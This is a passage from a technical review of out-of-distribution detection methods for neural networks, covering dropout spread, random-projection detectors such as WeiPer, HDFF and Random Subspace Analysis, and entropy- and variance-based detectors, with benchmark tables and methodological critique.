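The networks in these experiments were small even by 2022 standards, and the digit task is easy. Nguyen and colleagues compared spread only with features from the same dropout network, not with a detector that models the density of the training embeddings or with an ensemble of separately trained networks. They excluded density methods because computing limits or regulation prevent some users from storing training data or a model of it. The absence of an ensemble is harder to explain, because four of the six researchers had used ensembles for malware detection in 2021.

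A more basic gap is that the experiments do not isolate the effect of randomness. The detector with spread has an extra feature from every layer, while the detector without it uses no information from the hidden layers. The improvement could therefore come from the randomness, from access to the hidden layers, or from both. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) found in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ordinary hidden-layer activations can help without dropout.

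A suitable control would give the baseline detector one number per layer from a single pass without dropout, such as the embedding's norm or its cosine distance from the nearest class average. Both detectors would then have the same number of features from the same layers. If the detector using spread still did better, the advantage would have to come from the repeated passes.

The Euclidean experiment is a partial substitute. It added the same number of features from the same layers, but the forest gained only 0.004 on average, compared with 0.024 for cosine spread, so the cosine gain cannot be due merely to having more features. Euclidean spread also closely followed the norm at the last layer, so simple norms probably would not have added much either. The experiment does not rule out that other deterministic features, such as distances to class averages, could have helped.

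*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) measured how well networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, detect classes they have not seen. Averaging 30 dropout passes and taking the entropy worked better than using the maximum softmax probability from one pass. Because this comparison changed both the use of dropout and the score, the study also tested the entropy of a single pass without dropout. Dropout improved on this only slightly at most levels of difficulty, so part of its apparent benefit had come from using entropy. A few models became much better or worse with dropout.

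These gaps matter less given what Nguyen and colleagues set out to do. They wanted to improve detection with little extra work in systems that already run a dropout network, and to show why it helps to separate the direction of an embedding from its norm. They say explicitly that they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art detector. For someone who already runs a dropout network, the comparison with the three existing features is the right one, and the results on languages and Brazilian malware are encouraging. Someone choosing a detector from scratch needs comparisons that these experiments do not provide.

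### Replications and later uses

No independent replication of the hidden-layer experiments was known as of October 2026. Two later papers used similar digit datasets, but both cite the 2022 study only for its argument that OOD examples are scarce in practice. One is Raina's work on logits. The other, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025), averaged the logits of 500 sampled networks and did not use their spread.

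Raina and Schmah compared the averaged logits of a new input with those of its nearest neighbours in the training set, overall and within each class. With 5,000 training digits, the AUROC on the four OOD datasets ranged from 0.944 to 0.979. The same method on an ordinary network scored 0.003 to 0.038 lower, depending on the dataset. Sampling may therefore help even when the detector discards the disagreement between samples. But they trained the two networks differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling at test time either.

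The same paper also found that disagreement between sampled networks can be a weak signal. On CIFAR-10, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, averaged an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.912 for predictive entropy. The two were close on MNIST. Raina and Schmah attribute the difference to the simpler prior distribution they used for the weights on CIFAR-10. If they are right, the amount of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs depends on modelling choices that have little to do with the inputs.

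Recent studies that use dropout as a baseline have mostly used only the final layer's outputs. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), on brain–computer interfaces, scores inputs by the entropy of the average prediction. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses mutual information from 20 passes through an image classifier, with dropout only before the last layer. Every hidden embedding is therefore identical in all 20 passes, and only the logits have any spread. Many existing dropout networks may be built this way. If so, adding hidden-layer spread would require more than reading out values they already compute.

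The closest later use of the idea is a baseline called Rate-In, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) applies to molecules. Rate-In searches for a suitable dropout rate for each input at each layer, instead of fixing the rate and measuring how far the embeddings scatter. It first runs the layer without dropout as a reference, then runs it several times at a trial rate. It uses correlations to estimate how much information survives and adjusts the rate until the loss is acceptable. Unfamiliar inputs should lose information quickly, so they should end up with lower rates than familiar ones. This gives one rate per layer, much as Nguyen and colleagues obtain one spread per layer, but Rate-In measures the information lost within a layer, not the angles between embeddings.

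## Benchmark tests of detectors built on random projections

Researchers have tested detectors that use random projections on larger networks than Nguyen and colleagues used, and have compared them with more of the alternatives. WeiPer has the strongest results, having led on two of eight image benchmarks in 2024. It averages over random projections and does not directly measure how far apart they lie. Random Subspace Analysis does measure disagreement between projections, but it has been tested only on images that an attacker altered to cause errors.

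### WeiPer and the class weights

Projections need a reference, because their spread alone measures only the norm of the embedding. Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, used the weights of the final layer. Let $z$ be the embedding in the penultimate layer, which has $K$ units, and let $w_j$ be the weight vector of class $j$, so that the logit of that class is $w_j\cdot z$. WeiPer makes $r$ noisy copies of each weight vector:

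$$\tilde w_{i,j} = w_j + \delta\,\|w_j\|\,u_{i,j},$$

where $u_{i,j}$ is a random direction of length 1. The noise is therefore $\delta$ times as long as the weight vector. Projecting the embedding onto a noisy copy gives the original logit plus a random term:

$$\tilde w_{i,j}\cdot z = w_j\cdot z + \delta\,\|w_j\|\,(u_{i,j}\cdot z).$$

The random term has mean zero and standard deviation $\delta\|w_j\|\|z\|/\sqrt{K}$. The noise affects the softmax output only if it differs between classes, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged.

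Granz and colleagues got the best results with a $\delta$ of 2 or 4, depending on the score. At these values the noisy copies point about 63° or 76° away from the original weights. Little of the noise lines up with any one embedding, even at such large angles, because it is spread over all $K$ coordinates. With $K = 512$ and $\delta = 4$, the standard deviation of the random term is only 18% of $\|w_j\|\|z\|$, the largest value the logit could take.

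Averaging the noisy logits themselves would just recover the original logits. The simplest version of the detector, WeiPer+MSP, therefore applies softmax first and then averages the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the $r$ copies:

$$\mathrm{MSP}_{\mathrm{WeiPer}}(z)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_j\ \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde W_i z)_j ,$$

where $\tilde W_i$ holds the $i$-th noisy copy of every weight vector.

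For example, suppose that two classes have weight vectors of length 1, and two embeddings, with norms 12 and 50, both give the logits (10, 0). Without noise, both get a maximum probability of 0.99995. With 512 units and $\delta = 4$, the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of 2.1 for the first embedding and 8.8 for the second. The average maximum probability is then about 0.998 for the first and 0.97 for the second. The second embedding scores lower because its logit of 10 comes mainly from its length, and it points only weakly towards the class.

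Granz and colleagues motivate the noisy projections with the Cramér–Wold theorem, which states that a distribution is determined by its projections onto all directions. They add that the theorem has no direct implications for their detector. The theorem is about the distribution of many embeddings, while the detector scores one at a time. For a single embedding, the random terms carry information only about the norm of $z$, so as $r$ grows, the averaged score approaches a function of only the ordinary logits and that norm. The noise still gives the detector a useful way to combine these quantities.

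Granz and colleagues did not report the natural control of adding noise of the same size directly to the logits, without any projections. They found that larger values of $r$ improved the median result and reduced the variation between draws, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on particular directions.

### Comparing activation histograms

The full detector, WeiPer+KLD, adds a comparison with the training data. Granz and colleagues noticed that the activations of a familiar image, pooled without regard to which unit produced them, tend to have a characteristic distribution. In many images, for example, most activations are close to zero and the rest form a second cluster. The detector measures how far a new image departs from this pattern:

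1. Sort the $K$ activations of the image into a histogram with 60 to 100 bins.
2. Smooth the histogram, add a small constant so that no bin is empty, and rescale it to sum to one.
3. Compare it with the average histogram of the training images.
4. Repeat these steps with the $rC$ noisy logits, where $C$ is the number of classes.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. If $p_b$ is the share of the image's values in bin $b$ and $q_b$ is the average share in training, the sum of the two divergences is

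$$D=\sum_b (p_b-q_b)\log\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

Suppose there are only two bins, and 90% of training activations fall in the lower one. An image with 90% of its activations in the lower bin scores 0, one with 80% scores 0.08 and one with 99% scores 0.22. By this measure, the third image, which has almost no high activations, is more unusual than the second, which has twice the normal share.

The final score is

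$$S(x)=D_{\text{activations}}+\lambda_1 D_{\text{noisy logits}}-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MSP}_{\mathrm{WeiPer}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights chosen on validation data. The first term involves no randomness. It also ignores which units are active, so swapping the activations of two units does not change it.

The noise matters more for the second term. A ten-class classifier has only ten logits, too few for a useful histogram, but 100 noisy copies of each provide 1,000 values. With many copies, the histogram approaches a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each original logit. The curves are wider for embeddings with larger norms. The detector therefore uses the spread of the noisy logits indirectly, through the histogram's shape.

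### Results on eight benchmarks

Granz and colleagues used OpenOOD, a public framework that tests detectors on the same trained networks. The networks were ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and two models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ImageNet models were ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. Each of these four settings has a near-OOD and a far-OOD benchmark, for a total of eight benchmarks. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the OOD datasets in each benchmark.

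| Benchmark | Plain MSP | WeiPer+MSP | WeiPer+KLD | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.906 (KNN) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.946 (NAC) |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.813 (GEN) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.778 | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.870 (NAC) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, near | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.801 | 0.782 (ASH) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, far | 0.852 | 0.893 | 0.955 | 0.957 (ASH) |
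| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, near | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.801 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, far | 0.860 | 0.892 | 0.903 | 0.932 (NAC) |

KNN uses the distance to the nearest training embeddings, RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, and GEN scores inputs from the softmax probabilities. NAC compares neuron activity with histograms from the training data, and ASH modifies the activations before computing the logits. NAC has no near-OOD results in this comparison.

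WeiPer+KLD led on near-OOD detection for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet with ResNet50. The CIFAR-100 lead of 0.0006 is smaller than the variation between the three trained networks, so the result is effectively a tie. The ImageNet lead is larger, at 0.019, and WeiPer+KLD also had the highest AUROC on three of the five individual ImageNet datasets with ResNet50. The figures reported by Granz and colleagues do not support their claims of three leads out of eight and the best performance on all the near-OOD benchmarks.

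WeiPer+KLD's main strength is consistency. ASH, its closest rival on ResNet50, fell to an AUROC of 0.532 on near-OOD images with the transformer, barely better than chance. Granz and colleagues divided each detector's AUROC by the best AUROC on the same benchmark and averaged the results. WeiPer+KLD had the highest average on near-OOD images, 0.988, just ahead of RMDS at 0.984. On far-OOD images it averaged 0.959, well behind NAC at 0.999.

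None of these detectors reliably identifies near-OOD images from ImageNet. WeiPer+KLD had an FPR95 of 61% with ResNet50, compared with 63% for ASH. Granz and colleagues do not state which class they treated as positive, but the error rate is high either way.

These rankings are from 2024, so they do not show how WeiPer compares with the best detectors of 2026 or how it performs on newer models.

### What the noise contributes

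Comparing plain MSP with WeiPer+MSP gives the clearest evidence for the noisy projections, because both use the same basic score. Noise raised the AUROC on all eight benchmarks, by 0.007 to 0.041. The largest gains were on far-OOD images from ImageNet.

Granz and colleagues also combined WeiPer with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. They report that this consistently beats ordinary ReAct, but it did so on only five of the eight benchmarks, doing worse on both ResNet50 benchmarks and slightly worse on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of WeiPer, because WeiPer+ReAct uses the maximum softmax probability as its score while ordinary ReAct uses the energy of the logits.

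Two further tests on the CIFAR networks removed parts of WeiPer+KLD.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeiPer+KLD | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.814 | 0.790 |
| Without the MSP term | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.767 | 0.690 |
| Purely random directions | 0.696 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.672 |

On CIFAR-10, the histograms accounted for nearly all of the detector's performance. On CIFAR-100, removing the MSP term made the detector much worse. WeiPer+MSP, which uses no histograms, reached an AUROC of 0.813 for near-OOD images and 0.800 for far-OOD ones. Adding the histograms barely improved the first figure and lowered the second.

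Replacing the noisy class weights with directions that ignored the class weights caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10. This is expected, since raw projections reflect only the norm. Granz and colleagues give a related explanation based on the principal components of the CIFAR-10 embeddings, the directions along which the training data vary most. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed clearly along the first ten components, as many as there are classes, but differed much less along the next ten. Most random directions give little weight to those first ten components.

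### Tuning, data and transformers

WeiPer+KLD has more settings to tune than competing detectors. Even with $r$ fixed at 100, it has six: the amount of noise, the number of bins, two smoothing widths and two weights. Granz and colleagues chose them from a grid of 3,600 combinations using OpenOOD's validation data. The best settings differed between datasets, and the smoothing widths mattered most. A user without any unfamiliar images for tuning would have to guess the settings or reuse settings from another task.

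The detector also needs a large sample of training data to estimate the average histograms. Using ResNet50 and 50 noisy copies, its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.695 with 1,000 training images to 0.745 with 10,000, 0.777 with 100,000 and 0.803 with a million. The main comparison used 300,000. With 100,000 or fewer, WeiPer+KLD would have fallen behind ASH on the near-OOD benchmark where it had its clearest lead.

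On the transformer, WeiPer+KLD ranked sixth for near-OOD images and eighth for far-OOD images. Granz and colleagues suggest that this is because the penultimate layer of ViT-B/16 has fewer units than there are classes. Some units may have to represent several classes, which would blur the characteristic distribution of activations. They did not test this explanation on transformers with wider layers. WeiPer+MSP, which does not use histograms of activations, still improved on plain MSP by 0.013 and 0.031. The noise therefore helped, but detectors based on Mahalanobis distance performed better.

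With 100 copies, WeiPer+KLD turns the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier into 100,000. It took 882 seconds to score the ImageNet test data, compared with 224 for NAC and 14,507 for KNN. Scoring used 121 MiB of memory, while four other detectors used between 7 and 21 MiB. Setup used 1.4 GiB, compared with 31 GiB for KNN, because WeiPer+KLD stores average histograms instead of every training embedding. Using fewer copies would reduce the time and memory needed but also lower the typical accuracy.

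### Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion

WeiPer uses only the end of the network. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2021) used random projections to combine embeddings from many layers in *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Layers usually have different numbers of units, so a detector cannot simply add their embeddings. The method, HDFF, first maps them all into a space with $m = 10{,}000$ dimensions.

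For layer $l$, it reduces the activations to one number per channel by taking the maximum over all positions in the image. After subtracting the training average, this gives a vector $v_l$. The detector multiplies $v_l$ by a random matrix $P_l$ and adds up the results:

$$y=\sum_l P_l v_l .$$

Adding the vectors $y$ of all training images in class $c$ gives a class vector $d_c$. The score of a new image is the angle between its own vector and the closest class vector:

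$$\theta(x)=\min_c\ \arccos\frac{y\cdot d_c}{\|y\|\,\|d_c\|}.$$

Each matrix is semi-orthogonal, which means that $P_l^\top P_l = I$. It therefore preserves inner products exactly:

$$(P_l a)\cdot(P_l b)=a^\top P_l^\top P_l\, b=a\cdot b .$$

The detector maps each layer into a larger space, so it does not need the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which allows a small error in exchange for compression. The matrices are random so that different layers occupy nearly perpendicular parts of that space and interfere little when the detector adds them. Suppose an image's vector has an inner product of 12 with a class's total at one layer and 5 at another. After projection and addition, the inner product is about 17, plus small cross terms between the layers. With 10,000 dimensions, these cross terms typically change the cosine by about 0.01.

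HDFF gives almost the same score as joining the layer vectors end to end and measuring the angle directly, which involves no randomness. The projection keeps the combined vector at a fixed length however many layers there are. The detector draws each matrix only once and does not measure how the result varies between draws, because HDFF treats that variation as an error to eliminate. When Wilson and colleagues redrew the matrices ten times as a check, detection performance hardly varied between draws once the space had 1,000 dimensions or more.

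Wilson and colleagues tested the method on a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, and combined 76 sets of activations. Each test included one near-OOD dataset and ten far-OOD datasets, and the far-OOD figures are averages over the ten. The Gram-matrix detector in the table compares relationships between the channels of each layer with those seen in training.

| AUROC | HDFF | Gram matrices | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
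|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far OOD | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10, near OOD (CIFAR-100) | 0.754 | 0.794 | 0.878 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 0.960 | 0.987 | 0.839 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100, near OOD (CIFAR-10) | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.815 |

HDFF did much better than the output-based scores on far-OOD images and much worse on near-OOD images. The Gram-matrix detector has the same weakness, so random projection is probably not the cause. Wilson and colleagues explain that HDFF groups images with similar visual features. Images within 15° of the class vector for trucks closely resembled trucks, and those between 15° and 30° often showed other vehicles. HDFF could therefore score an unfamiliar kind of vehicle as in-distribution even if the classifier's output was uncertain.

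Changing how the network was trained helped more than changing the detector. A training objective that encourages classes to occupy perpendicular directions raised the near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.754 to 0.907. Wilson and colleagues also tested a version of the detector that uses a small network, trained to tell the HDFF vectors of ordinary training images from those of artificially altered ones. This version was excellent on most far-OOD datasets but unreliable on others. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was 0.541 on photographs of house numbers and a worse-than-chance 0.449 on CIFAR-10.

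Later layers generally detected unfamiliar images better than earlier ones, but the best layer varied with the OOD dataset. In most cases, combining 12 layers worked about as well as the best single layer or better, without needing OOD examples to find that layer. HDFF added little computation. Processing the CIFAR-10 test set took 6.0 seconds without a detector, 7.0 seconds with HDFF, and 31.4 seconds with Gram matrices.

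### Random Subspace Analysis

Drenkow and colleagues designed their detector for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Its reference is the average penultimate-layer embedding of each class. For each of $M$ random matrices, the detector projects the new embedding and all the class averages, then records which average is closest. It scores the input by the share of projections that agree on the most common class:

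$$A(x)=\frac{1}{M}\max_c\ \#\{m: \text{class } c \text{ is closest in projection } m\}.$$

If six of eight projections give the label cat, one gives dog and one gives frog, the agreement $A(x)$ is 0.75. The detector flags inputs whose agreement is below a threshold. The quantity $1-A(x)$ measures the spread of class labels rather than of distances or angles between vectors.

Drenkow and colleagues justify the method with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, because clean images should stay close to the same class when projections preserve distances. But the detector also needs some distortion, because if every projection preserved distances perfectly, the closest class would never change and every input would have an agreement of 1. The experiments mostly projected to 16 dimensions, where a squared distance typically has an error of about 35%. An error this large is enough to change the closest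 class when two class averages are almost equally far away, but usually not when one is much closer.

Their experiments fit this explanation. The table shows AUROCs with eight projections for a ResNet18 under PGD, an attack that changes the image in many small steps.

| Dimensions per projection | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
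| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.845 | 0.779 |

More accurate projections made detection worse. Drenkow and colleagues think this is because too little compression preserves features that an attacker can easily manipulate. The simpler explanation is that accurate projections rarely give different results, whatever the input. A detector could measure the same ambiguity without randomness by comparing an input's distances to the two closest class averages, but Drenkow and colleagues did not test this.

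Detection improved with more projections. With 16 dimensions, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under the same attack rose from 0.770 with two projections to 0.964 with eight and 0.980 with 32. With two projections, the agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many inputs have tied scores. Drenkow and colleagues warn against using too many projections, but their results kept improving up to 32, the largest number they tried.

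Random Subspace Analysis with eight projections had AUROCs of 0.915 to 0.975 across six attacks, three networks and two datasets. The two baselines, one based on Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.299 to 0.795. This gap exaggerates the method's advantage because all the detectors had only about 400 clean images for calibration. That is too few to estimate how 512 units vary together, which the Mahalanobis distance requires, but it can be enough to estimate ten class averages. With ten times as much data, the Mahalanobis baseline scored 0.833 to 0.904 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.928 to 0.973 for Random Subspace Analysis.

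The detector performed worse on harder tests. On a subset of ImageNet, the AUROC was between 0.744 and 0.790 for five of the attacks, even with 32 projections. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack reduced the AUROC to between 0.517 and 0.528, while three other attacks left it between 0.858 and 0.885. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

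### From adversarial examples to ordinary OOD inputs

The adversarial results do not carry over directly to ordinary OOD detection. Drenkow and colleagues kept only pairs in which the classifier recognised the clean image and misclassified the altered one. An attack moves the embedding from the true class towards a wrong one. The embedding may therefore end up between the two, where projections are likely to disagree, but the embedding of an unfamiliar input doesn't have to lie between classes.

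Suppose two class averages lie at positions 0 and 10 on a line. An embedding at −50 on the same line is far from both, but closer to the average at 0. Any projection scales all distances along the line by the same factor, so the average at 0 stays closer in every projection. The agreement is 1, and the detector accepts the embedding however far away it is. An embedding far from the line and equally distant from both averages would produce disagreement. Random Subspace Analysis should therefore catch OOD inputs with an ambiguous class and miss those that clearly resemble one class more than the others.

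The test closest to an ordinary OOD input used images with random noise added without using the network's weights. The AUROC ranged from 0.915 to 0.968 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This is mildly encouraging, but the test again included only images that the network misclassified because of the noise, and it provides little evidence about detecting images from new classes.

### Randomness in the three methods

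The three methods use random projections for different purposes.

| Detector | What is random | Reference | How it combines the results | Measure of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeiPer+MSP | Noise added to the class weights | Class weights | Averages the maximum probability | None |
| WeiPer+KLD | Noise added to the class weights | Class weights and average training histograms | Also pools the noisy logits in a histogram | Indirect, through the histogram's width |
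| HDFF | One matrix per layer | Class vectors | Adds the projected layers | None |
| Random Subspace Analysis | Several matrices for one layer | Class averages | Counts the closest classes | Disagreement between class labels |

The benchmark results therefore give little support for using the spread of randomised embeddings to detect OOD inputs. WeiPer has the strongest evidence on OOD data, but its gains can come from combining the logits with the norm. HDFF works best when its random matrices have almost no effect on the score. Random Subspace Analysis does rely on disagreement, but Drenkow and colleagues did not test it on ordinary OOD data.

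Granz and colleagues' comparison includes neither HDFF nor Random Subspace Analysis. WeiPer and HDFF can be compared roughly because both were tested on CIFAR-10 networks alongside the maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-100 images, WeiPer+KLD improved on that baseline by 0.025, while HDFF fell short of it by 0.124. On house numbers, which are easier to distinguish from CIFAR-10 photographs, WeiPer+KLD improved on it by 0.028 and HDFF by 0.034. The networks were different, so the small gap on house numbers means little, but the gap on CIFAR-100 is large enough to favour WeiPer.

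## Benchmark tests of detectors built on noisy representations

Random projections leave the network's own embedding unchanged, while other detectors disturb it or estimate how strongly the network would react to a disturbance. How well these detectors work depends heavily on the task. On text, a detector based on sensitivity between layers did better than most scores computed from the output, but Mahalanobis distance beat it in 15 of 16 comparisons.

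### Sampling a hidden layer with DropBlock

In *Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection*, Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues (2024) use entropy to measure the spread of a hidden layer's outputs. They run an image through the network several times with dropout or DropBlock on, estimate the entropy of the resulting vectors, and use the distribution of these entropies to detect unfamiliar images.

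DropBlock is a form of dropout for convolutional networks that removes whole patches of activations from feature maps, which are grids where each position describes one part of the image. When ordinary dropout removes a few isolated positions, little information is lost because neighbouring positions hold similar content.

Suppose a later unit sums a 4 × 4 patch of activations, all equal to 1. If ordinary dropout keeps each activation with probability 0.5, the sum averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2. If dropout instead keeps or drops the whole patch at once, also with probability 0.5, the sum is either 16 or 0, so the average is still 8 but the standard deviation rises to 8.

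Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, tested an early version on driving images. They used a Probabilistic U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel and can propose several answers for an ambiguous image. Its Prior Net predicts a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a hidden vector $z$, then draws $z$ from the normal distribution with those parameters. They applied DropBlock to the Prior Net's last feature map and ran each image through it 32 times, drawing one vector per pass. The layers before DropBlock produce the same output in every pass, so an efficient implementation could compute that output once.

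### The entropy of each coordinate

The entropy of a coordinate measures how widely its values are scattered. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$H=\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

This is 1.42 when $\sigma = 1$, and doubling $\sigma$ always adds 0.69. To estimate entropy without assuming a normal distribution, Arnez and colleagues cite a method that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987. It uses the distance $\rho_i$ from each of the $N$ samples to its nearest neighbour. In one dimension, the estimate is

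$$\hat H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\rho_i+\log\big(2(N-1)\big)+\gamma,$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is a constant. Widely scattered samples have large gaps between them and therefore a high entropy. The formula fails if two samples coincide, because it then takes the logarithm of zero. Drawing $z$ from a normal distribution avoids this, but ordinary dropout often sets the same unit to zero in several passes.

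In the Probabilistic U-Net, the samples scatter for two reasons. DropBlock changes the predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ between passes, and each draw from the normal distribution adds noise of its own. The total variance of a coordinate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2].$$

If the mean varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the network predicts a variance of 1, the total variance is 1.25, only a fifth of which comes from the shifting mean. The 2023 experiments had no version without DropBlock, so they do not show how much DropBlock contributed.

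Like Euclidean distance, entropy depends on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every sample by 10 adds 2.3 to the entropy of each coordinate. This matters less for a detector that learns which entropies are normal than for one that treats a larger spread as more unusual.

### Fitting a detector to the entropies

The 2023 detector learned from both ID and OOD images. For each group, it estimated the density of the entropies by placing a small bump at every training value and averaging the bumps. If $h$ holds the entropies of a new image, $f_{\text{ID}}$ and $f_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two densities, and the training set has equal numbers of each group, then

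$$P(\text{OOD}\mid h)=\frac{f_{\text{OOD}}(h)}{f_{\text{ID}}(h)+f_{\text{OOD}}(h)}.$$

A detector that needs only ID data can also use the same entropies. It can flag images for which $f_{\text{ID}}(h)$ is low, or for which $h$ has a large Mahalanobis distance from the ID average. Both methods flag unusually low entropies as well as unusually high ones.

The two approaches can disagree about an image that resembles neither group. Suppose its entropies have a density of $10^{-8}$ among ID images and $10^{-10}$ among the OOD examples. The classifier compares these densities and gives the image a 99% probability of being ID. A detector fitted only to ID images would flag it if typical ID images have much higher densities. But a classifier trained with good OOD examples can learn which differences matter, while an ID-only detector flags every rare combination of entropies.

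Density estimates become unreliable when there are many coordinates and few images. The quick-start example in *runia core*, a code library that includes the method, imports a step that reduces the number of coordinates by keeping only the main principal components of the data. This step can discard a direction in which the data vary little but an unfamiliar image stands out.

The example draws 16 samples and attaches its recorder to the dropout layer. If the recorder captures that layer's immediate output, the noise has not yet passed through any weights, and repeated sampling only summarises the activations that enter the layer.

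### Results on driving images

For the 2023 test, Arnez and colleagues trained the segmentation network on WoodScape, a set of fisheye-camera images from cars. The OOD images came from a companion set in which dirt obscures the lens. They trained the detector on 140 images of each kind and tested it on 60 of each. FPR90 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of positives, but the researchers do not state which class they treated as positive.

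| Feature | AUROC | FPR90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the hidden vector | 0.769 | 50% |
| Entropy of the whole vector, assumed Gaussian | 0.855 | 40% |
| Entropy of each coordinate | 0.946 | 16% |

The first two features are single numbers, whereas the third gives the classifier a separate number for each coordinate, so the fairest comparison is between the first two. With only 60 test images of each kind, the AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.04, but the advantage of the coordinate entropies over Mahalanobis distance is much larger than these errors.

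The entropies of the OOD images clustered at both high and very low values. Arnez and colleagues interpret the low values as overconfidence. A rule that flags only a large spread would miss the low-entropy images, but a density can represent both clusters, which may partly explain why the entropies worked well here. The low values are also evidence that unfamiliar inputs don't always have more spread.

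Dirt on a lens can blur or hide large parts of an image, so results from dirty lenses do not show whether the method would notice an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary street.

The 2024 version covers image classification, object detection and segmentation, all with convolutional networks. Arnez and colleagues report performance comparable to state-of-the-art methods and say their method is faster and lighter than other Bayesian approaches. They note that sampling methods had fallen out of favour because they needed more computation and performed worse than plain post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained network. Matching the best detectors would therefore be an improvement for sampling methods. The method could still need more computation than a post-hoc detector that requires only one pass, even if it needs less than other Bayesian approaches.

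For object detection and segmentation, the method gives one score for the whole image. This score could indicate that a scene is unusual but would not show which object is responsible. Arnez and colleagues demonstrate a version called LaREM on object detection in the BDD-100K driving dataset.

### Variance predicted by the network

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning*, built two detectors from a variance that a network learns to predict. They trained the network on unlabelled images using Barlow Twins and VICReg, self-supervised methods that alter each image in two ways and teach the network to give both versions similar embeddings. Further loss terms discourage different embedding coordinates from carrying the same information.

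In the probabilistic version, the network predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each coordinate, and training uses vectors drawn from these normal distributions. Large variances make it harder for the two versions of an image to match, so the network could simply shrink them towards zero. To prevent this, Janiak and colleagues add the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\big),$$

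averaged over the two versions. For a fixed mean, the penalty is smallest when the variance is 1. A variance of 0.1 adds $0.70\beta$ per coordinate. When the researchers made $\beta$ too small, the variances shrank and the embeddings became nearly deterministic.

SigmaMean scores an image by the mean of its predicted variances, and SigmaStd by their standard deviation. Neither detector needs repeated passes. Two images with variances (1, 1) and (0.1, 1.9) have the same SigmaMean, but only the second has a nonzero SigmaStd.

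The learned variance is very different from dropout spread. The network predicts the variance like any other output, and its training includes no examples of the variance an unfamiliar image should have. The variance can therefore be too small for such an image, just as a softmax probability can be too high.

Janiak and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on textures and on cropped and resized images from TinyImageNet and LSUN. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the test datasets and three runs. Each network predicted variances either for its main embedding or for the output of the projector, a small extra network that computes the vectors used in the training loss.

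| Detector | Needs labels | VICReg, projector | VICReg, embedding | Barlow Twins, projector | Barlow Twins, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigmaMean | No | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.691 | 0.749 |
| SigmaStd | No | 0.781 | 0.707 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.689 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| Maximum softmax probability | Yes | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| Entropy | Yes | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.828 |

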